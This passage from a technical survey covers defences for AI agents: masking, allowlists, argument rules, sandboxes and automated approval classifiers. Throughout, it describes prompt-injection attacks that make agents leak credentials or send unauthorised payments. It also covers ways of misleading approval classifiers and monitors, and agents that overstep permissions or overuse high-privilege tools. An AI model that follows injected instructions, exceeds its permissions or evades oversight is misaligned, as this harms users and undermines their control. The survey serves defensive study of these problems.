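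These findings seem to conflict with the large drops that Reddy and colleagues measured with an unchanged prompt. The likely explanation is that their unmasked models could still write out their reasoning, even when the prompt asked for JSON, and the mask prevented this. Nguyen and colleagues kept the reasoning and masked only the answer. Masking therefore appears to have little effect on performance when it is limited to the final answer, but it can reduce performance substantially when it covers the reasoning.

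### Valid calls with the wrong content

The difference between a valid call and a correct one is easy to see in small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems, such as two-step arithmetic and tracking who holds an object. The table compares asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a JSON format with only an answer field.

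| | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in a usable format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

For software that needs valid JSON, the two methods were almost equally accurate. The main difference was that enforcement replaced errors a parser would catch with errors it would miss. The effect also varied between models, and one of the three, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate under enforcement.

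Ray then had Qwen2.5-1.5B fill in calendar bookings. When JSON was only requested, the model got 91.5% of 200 bookings right, compared with 48.0% when the format was enforced. In one case, it booked 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting but got the person, date, time and topic right. Of the 104 faulty bookings with the format enforced, 102 had only the duration wrong.

Masking alone can't explain that drop. A mask changes an output only when the model would otherwise have written a blocked token, and all 200 unmasked bookings were already valid. Either the enforced grammar was stricter than the validity check, perhaps about spacing or field order, or something else differed between the two setups. Developers should therefore test the exact format they intend to enforce, even if the model already produces valid JSON without masking.

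Chavan found that masks can also correct content, but only when the error breaks a formatting rule. On 14 tasks, masking raised the share of valid outputs to 100% for all five models, from as low as 78.6%. Without the mask, two models wrote prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98". The mask forced them to write numbers, which were correct. On a task that required a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B called only the search tool, with or without a mask, because the format allowed a list with a single call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under the mask, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

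A syntactic rule can control what appears in the text, such as which tool names are allowed or whether an argument is a number. Rules on arguments can narrow the permitted calls further. But the grammar does not depend on the state of the world, so it accepts `{"heater":"on"}` both when the room is cold and when a curtain has fallen over the heater.

### A format needs a way to refuse

Suppose the user asks for heat, but an earlier message mentions the fallen curtain. The model assigns a 97% probability to a reply that warns the user, 2% to switching the heater on and 1% to switching it off. The mask blocks the warning at its first word. Decoding then rescales the remaining 3% to 100%, so the assistant switches the heater on two times out of three.

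For robots, the proof by induction requires at least one verified action in every state. A tool format can break the same condition if every valid output triggers an action, so that the model can't decline, ask a question or leave things as they are. The remedy is to make refusal a valid output, for example `{"heater":"no_change","reason":"..."}`.

The order of the fields also matters. A model can't change a token it has already written, so a refusal option earlier in the format doesn't help if the model detects a problem only after writing `"on"`. Putting a free-text field before the decision gives the model a chance to detect the problem before choosing.

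The software can also monitor the feasible mass, which is only 0.03 in this example. Reddy and colleagues use it to choose between several drafts, and a developer could use it to decide when to pause the agent and alert a person. Such an alert would need careful calibration, because the feasible mass can also be low when the model would have chosen the right action but expressed it in ordinary prose.

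### Rules about what a program does

Some researchers extend the mask from the form of the text to its meaning. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, do this for programs in C, a language in which some mistakes have unpredictable results. Their method targets three: dividing by zero, reading a variable before it has a value, and using a pointer that may be null, meaning that it points to nothing. For example, it should block the second line here:

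```
int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
*x = 16 / num;
```

The first line requests memory, which can fail and leave `x` null, and `num` could be zero. The line is acceptable if the program has already checked for both problems.

To decide whether the model may write a token, AGDecode turns the unfinished program into logical conditions, with placeholders for the parts still to come. An automatic solver then looks for a way to fill in the placeholders that satisfies all the safety rules. If none exists, the mask blocks the token. Maghera and colleagues prove that this works perfectly with an ideal solver.

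A real solver sometimes runs out of time. The software can then block the token, which is safe but may exclude good programs, or let it through, in which case a later check may settle the question. The researchers let such tokens through when they tested CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks at three levels of randomness, with a limit of 5 seconds per check.

| Result of the check | Share of checks | Median time |
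|---|---|---|
| Token blocked | 39–46% | 1–2 milliseconds |
| Token approved | 31–39% | 1.1–2.0 seconds |
| Out of time, token allowed | 22–25% | 5 seconds |

At the lowest randomness setting, the 912 timeouts add up to about a minute per task. Half-finished expressions cause most of them. After `arr[i`, the solver has to account for every expression that begins with "i", but the finished statement is often easy to check. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement and going back if the check fails.

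The software can't yet go back and revise earlier tokens. If a late check finds a fault, any token written since the last successful check could be responsible. The model also sometimes gets stuck without a timeout. For example, once it has written `*` to dereference a pointer, it has to name one that is safe to dereference, and if there isn't one, it's too late to add the missing test. The rules also don't include a full model of memory, so they can't guarantee memory safety in general.

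### Rules about robot plans

The meaning of a robot plan depends on the order of its actions. A robot can't put a plate in a dishwasher until it is holding the plate and the door is open. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces such rules while a language model writes the plan.

A single automaton for both the JSON format and the state of the household would need about 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task. Meta-Ctrl uses two automata instead. One follows the tokens and enforces the format, while the other tracks the household's state and advances only when an action such as `OPEN(dishwasher)` is complete. Together they have about 57,000 states and need 1.6 gigabytes. Meta-Ctrl also reduces the distortion from step-by-step masking by estimating the chance of a valid ending, the $h$ in the exact rule, with a simpler statistical model that is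 quick to compute.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 342 simulated household tasks.

| Setup | Plans that run | Tasks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Mask for format only | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Masks for format and actions | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Meta-Ctrl | 97.7% | 90.4% |
| Search through permitted plans, no language model | 93.1% | 83.8% |

The format mask got almost every plan to run, but almost none succeeded because the model ended its plans in the shortest way the format allowed and achieved nothing. A developer who measured only whether plans run would have counted this as a great improvement.

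The last row shows how much the rules contribute. They include the task's goal as well as the conditions for each action, so a simple search through the permitted plans does about as well as a masked language model. The large gains therefore require someone to write down the goal in a form that an automaton can check. On a second benchmark, BEHAVIOR, the prompts state fewer of the conditions. Meta-Ctrl raised the share of executable plans on that benchmark from 16% to 89%, but the share of tasks achieved rose only from 10% to 34%. The rules also rejected 17% of the benchmark's own correct plans. If the rules make a task impossible, Meta-Ctrl enforces only the format, so the guarantee about actions no longer applies.

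The researchers also tried three tasks on a real robot arm, 20 times each. With constrained decoding, all 60 plans were valid and the arm completed 51 of them, compared with 3 valid plans and 2 completed tasks for the language model alone. Most of the failures came from the camera system or the grasp. The guarantee applies to the state the robot perceives, so a plan can follow every rule and still fail if the camera mistakes a closed door for an open one.

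### Rules with deadlines

Some robot models choose movements directly instead of writing a plan. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) restricts such models with rules written in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for requirements that involve time. A rule might require the robot to reach a charger within 150 steps, stay there for 10 steps and never enter the bedroom.

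Their method keeps the action probabilities as close as possible to the model's own while excluding any action from which the rule can't be met. The solution is an ordinary action mask, and the difficult part is finding which actions it should allow. The researchers train a separate backup policy solely to satisfy the rule. For each available action, the software simulates taking it and then following the backup policy until the deadline. If the simulated run satisfies the rule, the mask allows the action. The robot can therefore search for an object as long as it still has time to satisfy the rule.

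Three robot models had to find a laptop in a simulated house. The rule required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. Each combination of model and backup policy had 200 runs. Without the method, the models had no information about the rule and never satisfied it. With the method, they satisfied the rule in every run but found the laptop less often.

| Robot model | Laptop found, no rule | With first backup policy | With second backup policy |
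|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC's performance fell the most, probably because it learned only by imitating expert routes and following the rule took it to places those routes never covered. PoliFormer was trained only with reinforcement learning, while FLaRe is SPOC with further reinforcement learning. The backup policy also mattered. A cautious one can rule out actions that a better one would show to be harmless, so the same rule can reduce performance more than necessary.

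The guarantee requires a backup policy that can satisfy the rule from the start, and a simulation that predicts the robot's movements exactly. The test house met the second condition because the robot was a single point that moved exactly 20 centimetres at a time among fixed, mapped obstacles. If a real robot's wheels slip, it may reach a position where no action passes the check. The software then follows the backup policy anyway, and the robot may miss its deadline.

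## Tool allowlists and rules on arguments

A tool call can be well-formed and make sense for the task even though the user never authorised it. To catch such calls, developers put a checker between the language model and the programs that carry out its requests.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to an electricity supplier, BillPay. The agent pays through a tool call, which takes five steps:

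1. The host software, which runs the model, shows it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and some arguments to fill in.
2. The model writes `send_money("BillPay", 100)`. So far, the call is only text.
3. A checker compares the call with its rules.
4. If the call passes, the host software sends it to the bank with the user's login details.
5. The bank's reply becomes part of the text that the model reads before its next step.

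If a tool call fails the check, the model usually gets an error message and can try something else. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that the host should decide separately whether to allow each call. Otherwise, an agent with a login can do anything the login permits, whatever the user asked for.

### What a rule can restrict

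Rules for the payment agent could apply at five different points.

| What the rule restricts | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the model can see | Show `read_file` and `send_money`, hide `change_password` | Any misuse of the visible tools |
| Tools it may call now | Allow one payment, after the agent has read the bill | A wrong payment at the right time |
| Arguments | The recipient must be BillPay and the amount $100 | Misuse of any argument without a rule |
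| Data that comes back | Return the payee and amount, not the whole file | False data in those two fields |
| What a sub-agent inherits | A helper that reads bills gets no payment tool | A helper with a broader login of its own |

Hiding a tool from the model resembles applying an action mask, but the model can still write the tool's name. It may invent the name or copy it from a malicious email. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) places a proxy between agents and their tools. The proxy therefore checks permissions when it lists the tools and again at each call.

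Sub-agents are models that the main agent starts to do part of a job. In Surapani and colleagues' scheme, authority passes from the user to the company running the agent, then to the main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tools, and it should only shrink along the way. Uppala's proxy doesn't enforce this, so a sub-agent with broader permissions than the agent that started it could misuse them.

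### Why a list of names is too coarse

An allowlist that contains `send_money` accepts `send_money("Mallory", 100)` as readily as the payment to BillPay. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, fix this by authorising one specific payment:

| Part of the rule | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | `send_money` |
| Recipient | BillPay, from the user's request |
| Amount | 100, from the user's request |
| Number of uses | 1 |

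Ordinary code checks each call against this rule, so no wording in an email can make it accept Mallory. The one-use limit also stops the agent from paying the same bill twice.

If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file without naming the recipient, the rule can require the recipient to come from that file. An account number from an unrelated message fails the check, but an attacker who can edit the bill can still redirect the money.

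Li and colleagues tested such rules on 285 unauthorised calls. Checking only the tool's name stopped 31 of them. Checking where the arguments came from stopped another 23, checking the stage of the task stopped 113, and limiting the number of uses stopped 113 more. These numbers partly reflect how many calls of each kind the researchers added to the test. The remaining five calls all came from one task, where the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord", so no check on where a value came from can catch them.

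### Filtering tools to stop prompt injection

Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorisation. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that follows them acts with the user's authority. Rules on tool calls can block the actions the attacker wants without recognising the malicious text.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of such attacks. It has 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and the chat application Slack, which combine with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. One defence tested was a *tool filter*. Before the agent reads any outside material, the model picks the tools that the user's request needs, and the software removes the rest. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%.

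It works well because many of the tasks only require reading, while the attacks require sending or changing something. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe where it fails:

- In 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack.
- Sometimes nobody can choose the tools in advance, because the agent learns what to do only from an earlier result.
- If the agent keeps its memory between tasks, an injection can tell it to wait for a task that comes with the right tools.
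- An injection can also distort a result without any forbidden call, for example by making the agent recommend a particular hotel.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) rescored the published GPT-4o runs on 76 of the tasks. Attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time without a defence and 6.5% with the filter. In runs without an attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it, a difference of two tasks. The filter therefore did not measurably reduce this agent's capability.

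It did have a drawback when Li and colleagues ran it with a different model, Qwen3-max. They compared it with their own method and with CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% |
| Tool filter | 1.5% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 43.1% |
| ToolFence | 0% | 64.3% |

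Qwen3-max may have picked shorter lists of tools than GPT-4o, which would reduce both attacks and completed tasks and could explain the difference. Neither paper tests this. ToolFence took about 1.6 times as long per task as an undefended agent, and CaMeL about 13 times as long.

### What each kind of rule adds

Shavit also measured the effect of making the rules stricter. A model writes a plan from the user's request, listing the permitted tools, any arguments that the request determines, and the order of the steps. Code then checks each tool call against the plan. It blocks calls to the wrong tool or in the wrong order, and flags calls with unexpected arguments for review.

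| Rules in force | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with a blocked call | Harmless tasks with a blocked or flagged call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Tools and arguments, but no checks on reading the user's own data | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |

The list of allowed tools provides most of the protection. Rules about the order of steps add little and block many harmless tasks, because an agent can often do the same steps in a different order.

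Exempting tools that only read the user's own data halves the number of blocked tasks without letting more attacks succeed, because nearly every attack must eventually send or change something. A tool that fetches web pages is less safe to exempt than it looks, because the address can carry stolen data to the attacker's server. When Shavit exempted that tool as well, attack success under the strictest rules rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

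These figures come from replaying old logs. They overstate both security and the loss of usefulness, because a real agent might find another route after a refusal. The logs also come from a model that was easy to attack. When Shavit tried the same kind of attack on GPT-5.2 with no defence, it failed in all 20 runs, although the model read the malicious text each time. Twenty runs can't rule out a 10% success rate, and a persistent attacker can try more than once. Still, the large reductions in these tables apply to older or weaker models, and these defences would help a current model less.

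### Rules that change during the task

If a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says, the tools the agent needs aren't known until it has read the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles this by letting a language model rewrite the rules as the task proceeds.

At first, the rules allow only a search for Alice's email. Her email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the checker blocks the call, and the agent still posts the summary.

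The model that rewrites the rules also reads the malicious message, so an attacker could try to fool it too. To guard against this, an automatic solver compares each new set of rules $P'$ with the current set $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the new rules take effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink without approval but never grow.

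With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept task performance about the same. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every rule update that expanded the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% depends on GPT-4o proposing sensible rules and not on the approval step. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

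Using a weaker model to write the rules can make the same system much less useful. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) used the small model Qwen2.5-7B both to act as the agent and to write the rules. They tested eight user tasks per application, combined each task with several attacks, and repeated everything three times. The completion rates in the table come from runs under attack.

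| Application | Attacks succeed, no defence | Attacks succeed, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

In the last application, Progent halved the number of completed tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. It prevented no attacks, because the small model never followed the injected instructions even without Progent. The contrast with Shi and colleagues' results suggests that poorly written rules caused most of the drop in completed tasks, but Narisetty and colleagues didn't test a better rule writer with the same agent.

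Another attack on Progent targeted the rule writer by presenting the malicious call as a routine step that the user had already approved. It succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary attack. This is weak evidence that Progent resists such attacks, since the milder wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey.

### Who writes the rules

The company that runs an agent can write fixed rules that apply to every task. In Uppala's proxy, a policy file gives each role certain categories of tools, so an analytics agent never gets payment tools. Progent accepts several layers of fixed rules, for example from an organisation, a developer and a user. If a higher layer forbids a call, no lower layer can allow it.

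Fixed rules can't fit every request. An agent needs to send email when the user says "email Alice an update", but not when the user asks for a summary of unread messages. A fixed rule that allows email for the first task leaves the second open to attack. So the tool filter, Progent, ToolFence and Shavit's system all have a model write rules for each request. The model writes the first version before it reads any outside material, so an injection can't influence that version.

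The main weakness of these rules is that the request often contains too little information to write them. Shavit's plans permitted about 4 tools on average, from catalogues of 11 to 28. About 15% of harmless runs needed a tool that the plan had left out, and 61% of the planned steps had no rule on arguments, usually because the agent had to look up the values first.

Some systems let a second model grant missing permissions during the task, which makes a large difference to usefulness. Li and colleagues removed one part of ToolFence at a time and tested the rest on a separate benchmark of attacks, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent.

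| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without rules on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |
| A model judges every call, with no fixed rules | 7.0% | 42.0% |

The agent completed fewer tasks without new permissions than with no defence at all. Almost five times as many attacks succeeded when there were no rules on arguments.

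But attackers can also target a model that can grant permissions. Some spread their instructions over several records, so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step in the user's task. These multi-step attacks still succeeded against ToolFence in 20% to 38% of cases, depending on the agent's model. Li and colleagues attribute some of these successes to the reviewing model granting overly broad permissions.

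Shavit's reviewing model isn't shown what the tools return, so injected text can reach it only through the arguments of a call. With tool and argument rules in force and private reads exempt, it allowed 7 of 28 harmless calls that the checker had stopped, and none of 226 harmful ones. Most of the harmless calls stayed blocked because, without the tool outputs, the reviewer can't check whether an argument came from a legitimate source.

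People can approve the exceptions instead, though approval works better when prompts are rare. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts.

### Telling a model which tools it may use

A developer could skip the checker and tell the model which tools it may not use. Uppala tested this with 200 requests designed so that the most relevant tool was one the agent wasn't permitted to use. In one, an analytics agent received a message from someone who claimed to be the chief financial officer and demanded an urgent $5,000 refund. The table shows how often each model chose an unauthorised tool.

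| Model | No guidance | Told which tools it may use | Other tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Instructions helped, but it would be hard to predict how much they would help with a new model. The zeros follow from the design, since the proxy refuses any call outside the agent's permissions.

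The first two columns probably overstate the problem, because the test forced the models to call a tool every time. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With instructions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 13%. Hiding the unpermitted tools raised Llama's figure to 29%. It still called a permitted tool for most of the requests, which can be a mistake even though the call is authorised.

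Hiding tools also raised Llama's success rate on 140 legitimate requests from 73.6% to 82.1%, perhaps because it had fewer tools to mix up, but lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%.

### Training a model to prefer weaker tools

An agent can stay within its permissions and still use more power than it needs, for example by editing a whole database to correct one record. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, and any of the six can do the job. The low-privilege tools sometimes fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

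In the study, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool before trying all the weaker ones 64.9% of the time, compared with less than 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

General safety training didn't stop agents from using high-privilege tools unnecessarily. One method taught Qwen2.5-7B to refuse most harmful requests, but the model's rate of such use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Asking the agent to use the least powerful tool helped at first, but the effect weakened after errors.

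Yang and colleagues then trained three small models for this behaviour, first on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning, using a reward that ranked the possible outcomes. The reward was highest when the model finished the task with a low-privilege tool. Using a high-privilege tool was acceptable after a serious attempt with low-privilege ones, and the largest penalty was for using a high-privilege tool without trying any low-privilege ones. A failed attempt could still get partial credit if the model had used only low-privilege tools.

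After training, Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use fell from 64.9% of scenarios to 27.0%. The rate ended at 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length. All three models kept at least 95% of their original scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool choice.

An allowlist with only the three weaker tools would have reduced the rate to zero in every scenario, without any training. Outside a benchmark, though, whoever writes the list has to know in advance that the weaker tools are enough. If the list leaves out a necessary tool, the agent can't finish the task. An agent trained to prefer the weaker tools could still use the stronger one in such cases.

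An easier option is to show the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added labels such as "administer, cost 9/10" to the tool descriptions in the same scenarios. Across eight models, the labels reduced premature use of high-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels about response times did not reduce it. Often the agent still used the powerful tool, but only after every weaker one had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to use minimal privileges worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks that an agent finished without any high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using such labels alongside enforced permissions, not instead of them.

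## Sandboxes for agents with general-purpose tools

An allowlist works for the bill-paying agent because each tool on it does one job. Coding agents usually have a *shell*, a program that runs text commands, or an interpreter that runs any code the agent writes. Once either is on the allowlist, leaving other tools off achieves little. If a developer removes `send_money` but keeps `run_command`, and the bank login is stored on the same computer, the agent can write a script that contacts the bank directly.

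Rules on arguments help less with shell commands than with payments, because the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete old build files and compile a program again. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes, so the same command may remove only the build folder in one project but the source code and its version history in another.

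Simple commands can also have unexpected uses. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Claude Code through `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer responds. Claude Code ran `ping` without asking for approval, and instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use it to leak secret keys.

Some users weaken their own lists by approving whole categories of commands. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) studied internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that starts with `python`, which lets the agent run any Python program. OpenAI's documentation recommends narrow rules, such as one that only allows running a project's tests. Anthropic's *How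 we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode switches off the broad rules it recognises, but Anthropic expects its list of such rules to be incomplete.

### Limiting what a program can reach

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network connections available in its environment. A sandbox limits access to these resources rather than which commands the agent can run. The operating system applies the limits to each command and to every program that the command starts, so an attempt to delete a file faces the same limits whether it comes from the shell, a script or a build tool.

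A sandbox needs both file and network limits, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. An agent that can read private files and connect to any server can send those files to an attacker. An agent that has no network access but can change any file could tamper with programs outside the sandbox and connect through them.

Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, a separate program holds the user's login for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. This program checks each request, for example to make sure the agent is uploading only to the permitted branch, and then adds the login. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex can use secrets while it sets up the agent's environment but removes them before the agent starts.

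A sandbox also has to restrict programs that ignore its settings. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a first version that blocked the network by changing settings that most programs follow. This cut off ordinary tools, but any program could ignore the settings and connect anyway. OpenAI's current version runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows user account, and a firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. Setting this up requires administrator rights, which the first version was designed to avoid.

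### Three sandbox designs

Anthropic's May 2026 post on containment describes a different design for each of three products. The chat service claude.ai uses a temporary *container*, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses a sandbox built into the user's operating system. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, uses a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

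| Product | What the agent can do | Most damage if the sandbox holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Run code and create files that last for one session | Loss of the container's contents | No access to the user's own files |
| Claude Code | Read the user's files, change those in the project folder, and use the network with approval | Damage to the project folder, plus leaks through approved connections | The user has to understand shell commands |
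| Claude Cowork | Work on files in folders the user selects | Damage to or leaks from those folders | A full virtual machine has to start |

These limits don't cover outside services that the user connects. An agent that can send email through a connected account, for example, can do so from inside any of the three sandboxes.

Anthropic designed the sandboxes for Claude Code and Cowork partly around what their users can judge. Programmers can usually tell what a shell command does, so Claude Code can ask them to approve exceptions to its sandbox. Cowork's users often can't tell, so its virtual machine has a fixed boundary.

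OpenAI made similar choices for Codex. The cloud version runs in a container on OpenAI's servers. By default, the local version can write only to the project folder and has no network access. Wiesen rejected a virtual machine for the Windows version because the agent has to work with the user's actual files and tools. He also rejected AppContainer, Windows' built-in sandbox, because it suits apps whose exact needs are known in advance, while a coding agent may need almost any program on the computer.

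A sandbox doesn't prevent damage inside its boundary. For example, `make clean` could delete the source code, because the agent is allowed to write to the project folder. Codex makes the project's version history read-only, so the user can at least recover saved versions. Cowork has a setting that lets the agent edit files but not delete them, though the agent could still overwrite their contents.

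The boundary also has to be in place before the agent reads anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In one, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could contain commands that ran immediately. Anthropic now delays this step until the user has agreed.

### How well people review commands

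Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change, shell command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic is concerned that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if that many were harmless.

A later experiment tested this more directly by planting dangerous commands among the requests. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of them, while auto mode's classifier caught 89%. Planted commands may be easier or harder to recognise than an agent's real mistakes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that routine approval provides little protection.

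Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use. This figure measures interruptions, not harm. Users may review the remaining requests more carefully, but Anthropic hasn't reported whether they do.

Approval can't help when an attacker has already deceived the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 trials of the prompt. Anthropic's classifiers and training rely on what the user wants, and here the user made the request. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the connection would have stopped the theft.

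### Automated approval

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check, but shell commands and web requests do. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow a dangerous action, and malicious text in a web page can't reach the classifier directly.

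The check has two stages. A quick first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reviews the blocked actions and releases any it classifies as safe. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
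| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions. It can only release actions that the first stage stopped, so it cannot catch dangerous ones that the first stage missed. It also releases some dangerous actions by mistake, so there are fewer interruptions but more misses.

The 17% miss rate is about 9 of the 52 overreaching actions. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30% (a 95% confidence interval). This estimate is enough to show that the classifier misses a substantial share of such actions, but it is too imprecise to compare the classifier with similar products. The 11% miss rate in the August experiment falls within this range, so it isn't evidence that the classifier had improved.

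The interval is also valid only if the 52 actions are typical. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier might also miss more often.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared version history.

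Auto mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If each overreaching attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that makes only such attempts has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in its first three. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an agent may repeat the same mistake or learn from a refusal.

Auto mode has nevertheless become the normal way to use Claude Code. By November 2026, interactive sessions started in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

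OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its use within OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

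Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreaching actions in tests with synthetic examples, a figure that isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83% on real actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands. They also note that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check.

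### Running a command before approving it

Wu and colleagues built Caper to handle commands whose text doesn't show their effects. Caper saves a copy of the agent's environment, runs the command with the network disconnected, and records what changes. A language model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves the changes, they stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

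A test of Caper used 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command. In Claude Code with its standard auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper approved commands instead. The agent and the reviewer ran on the same models in both setups, but neither model was Anthropic's, so the 62.7% doesn't measure the product that customers use.

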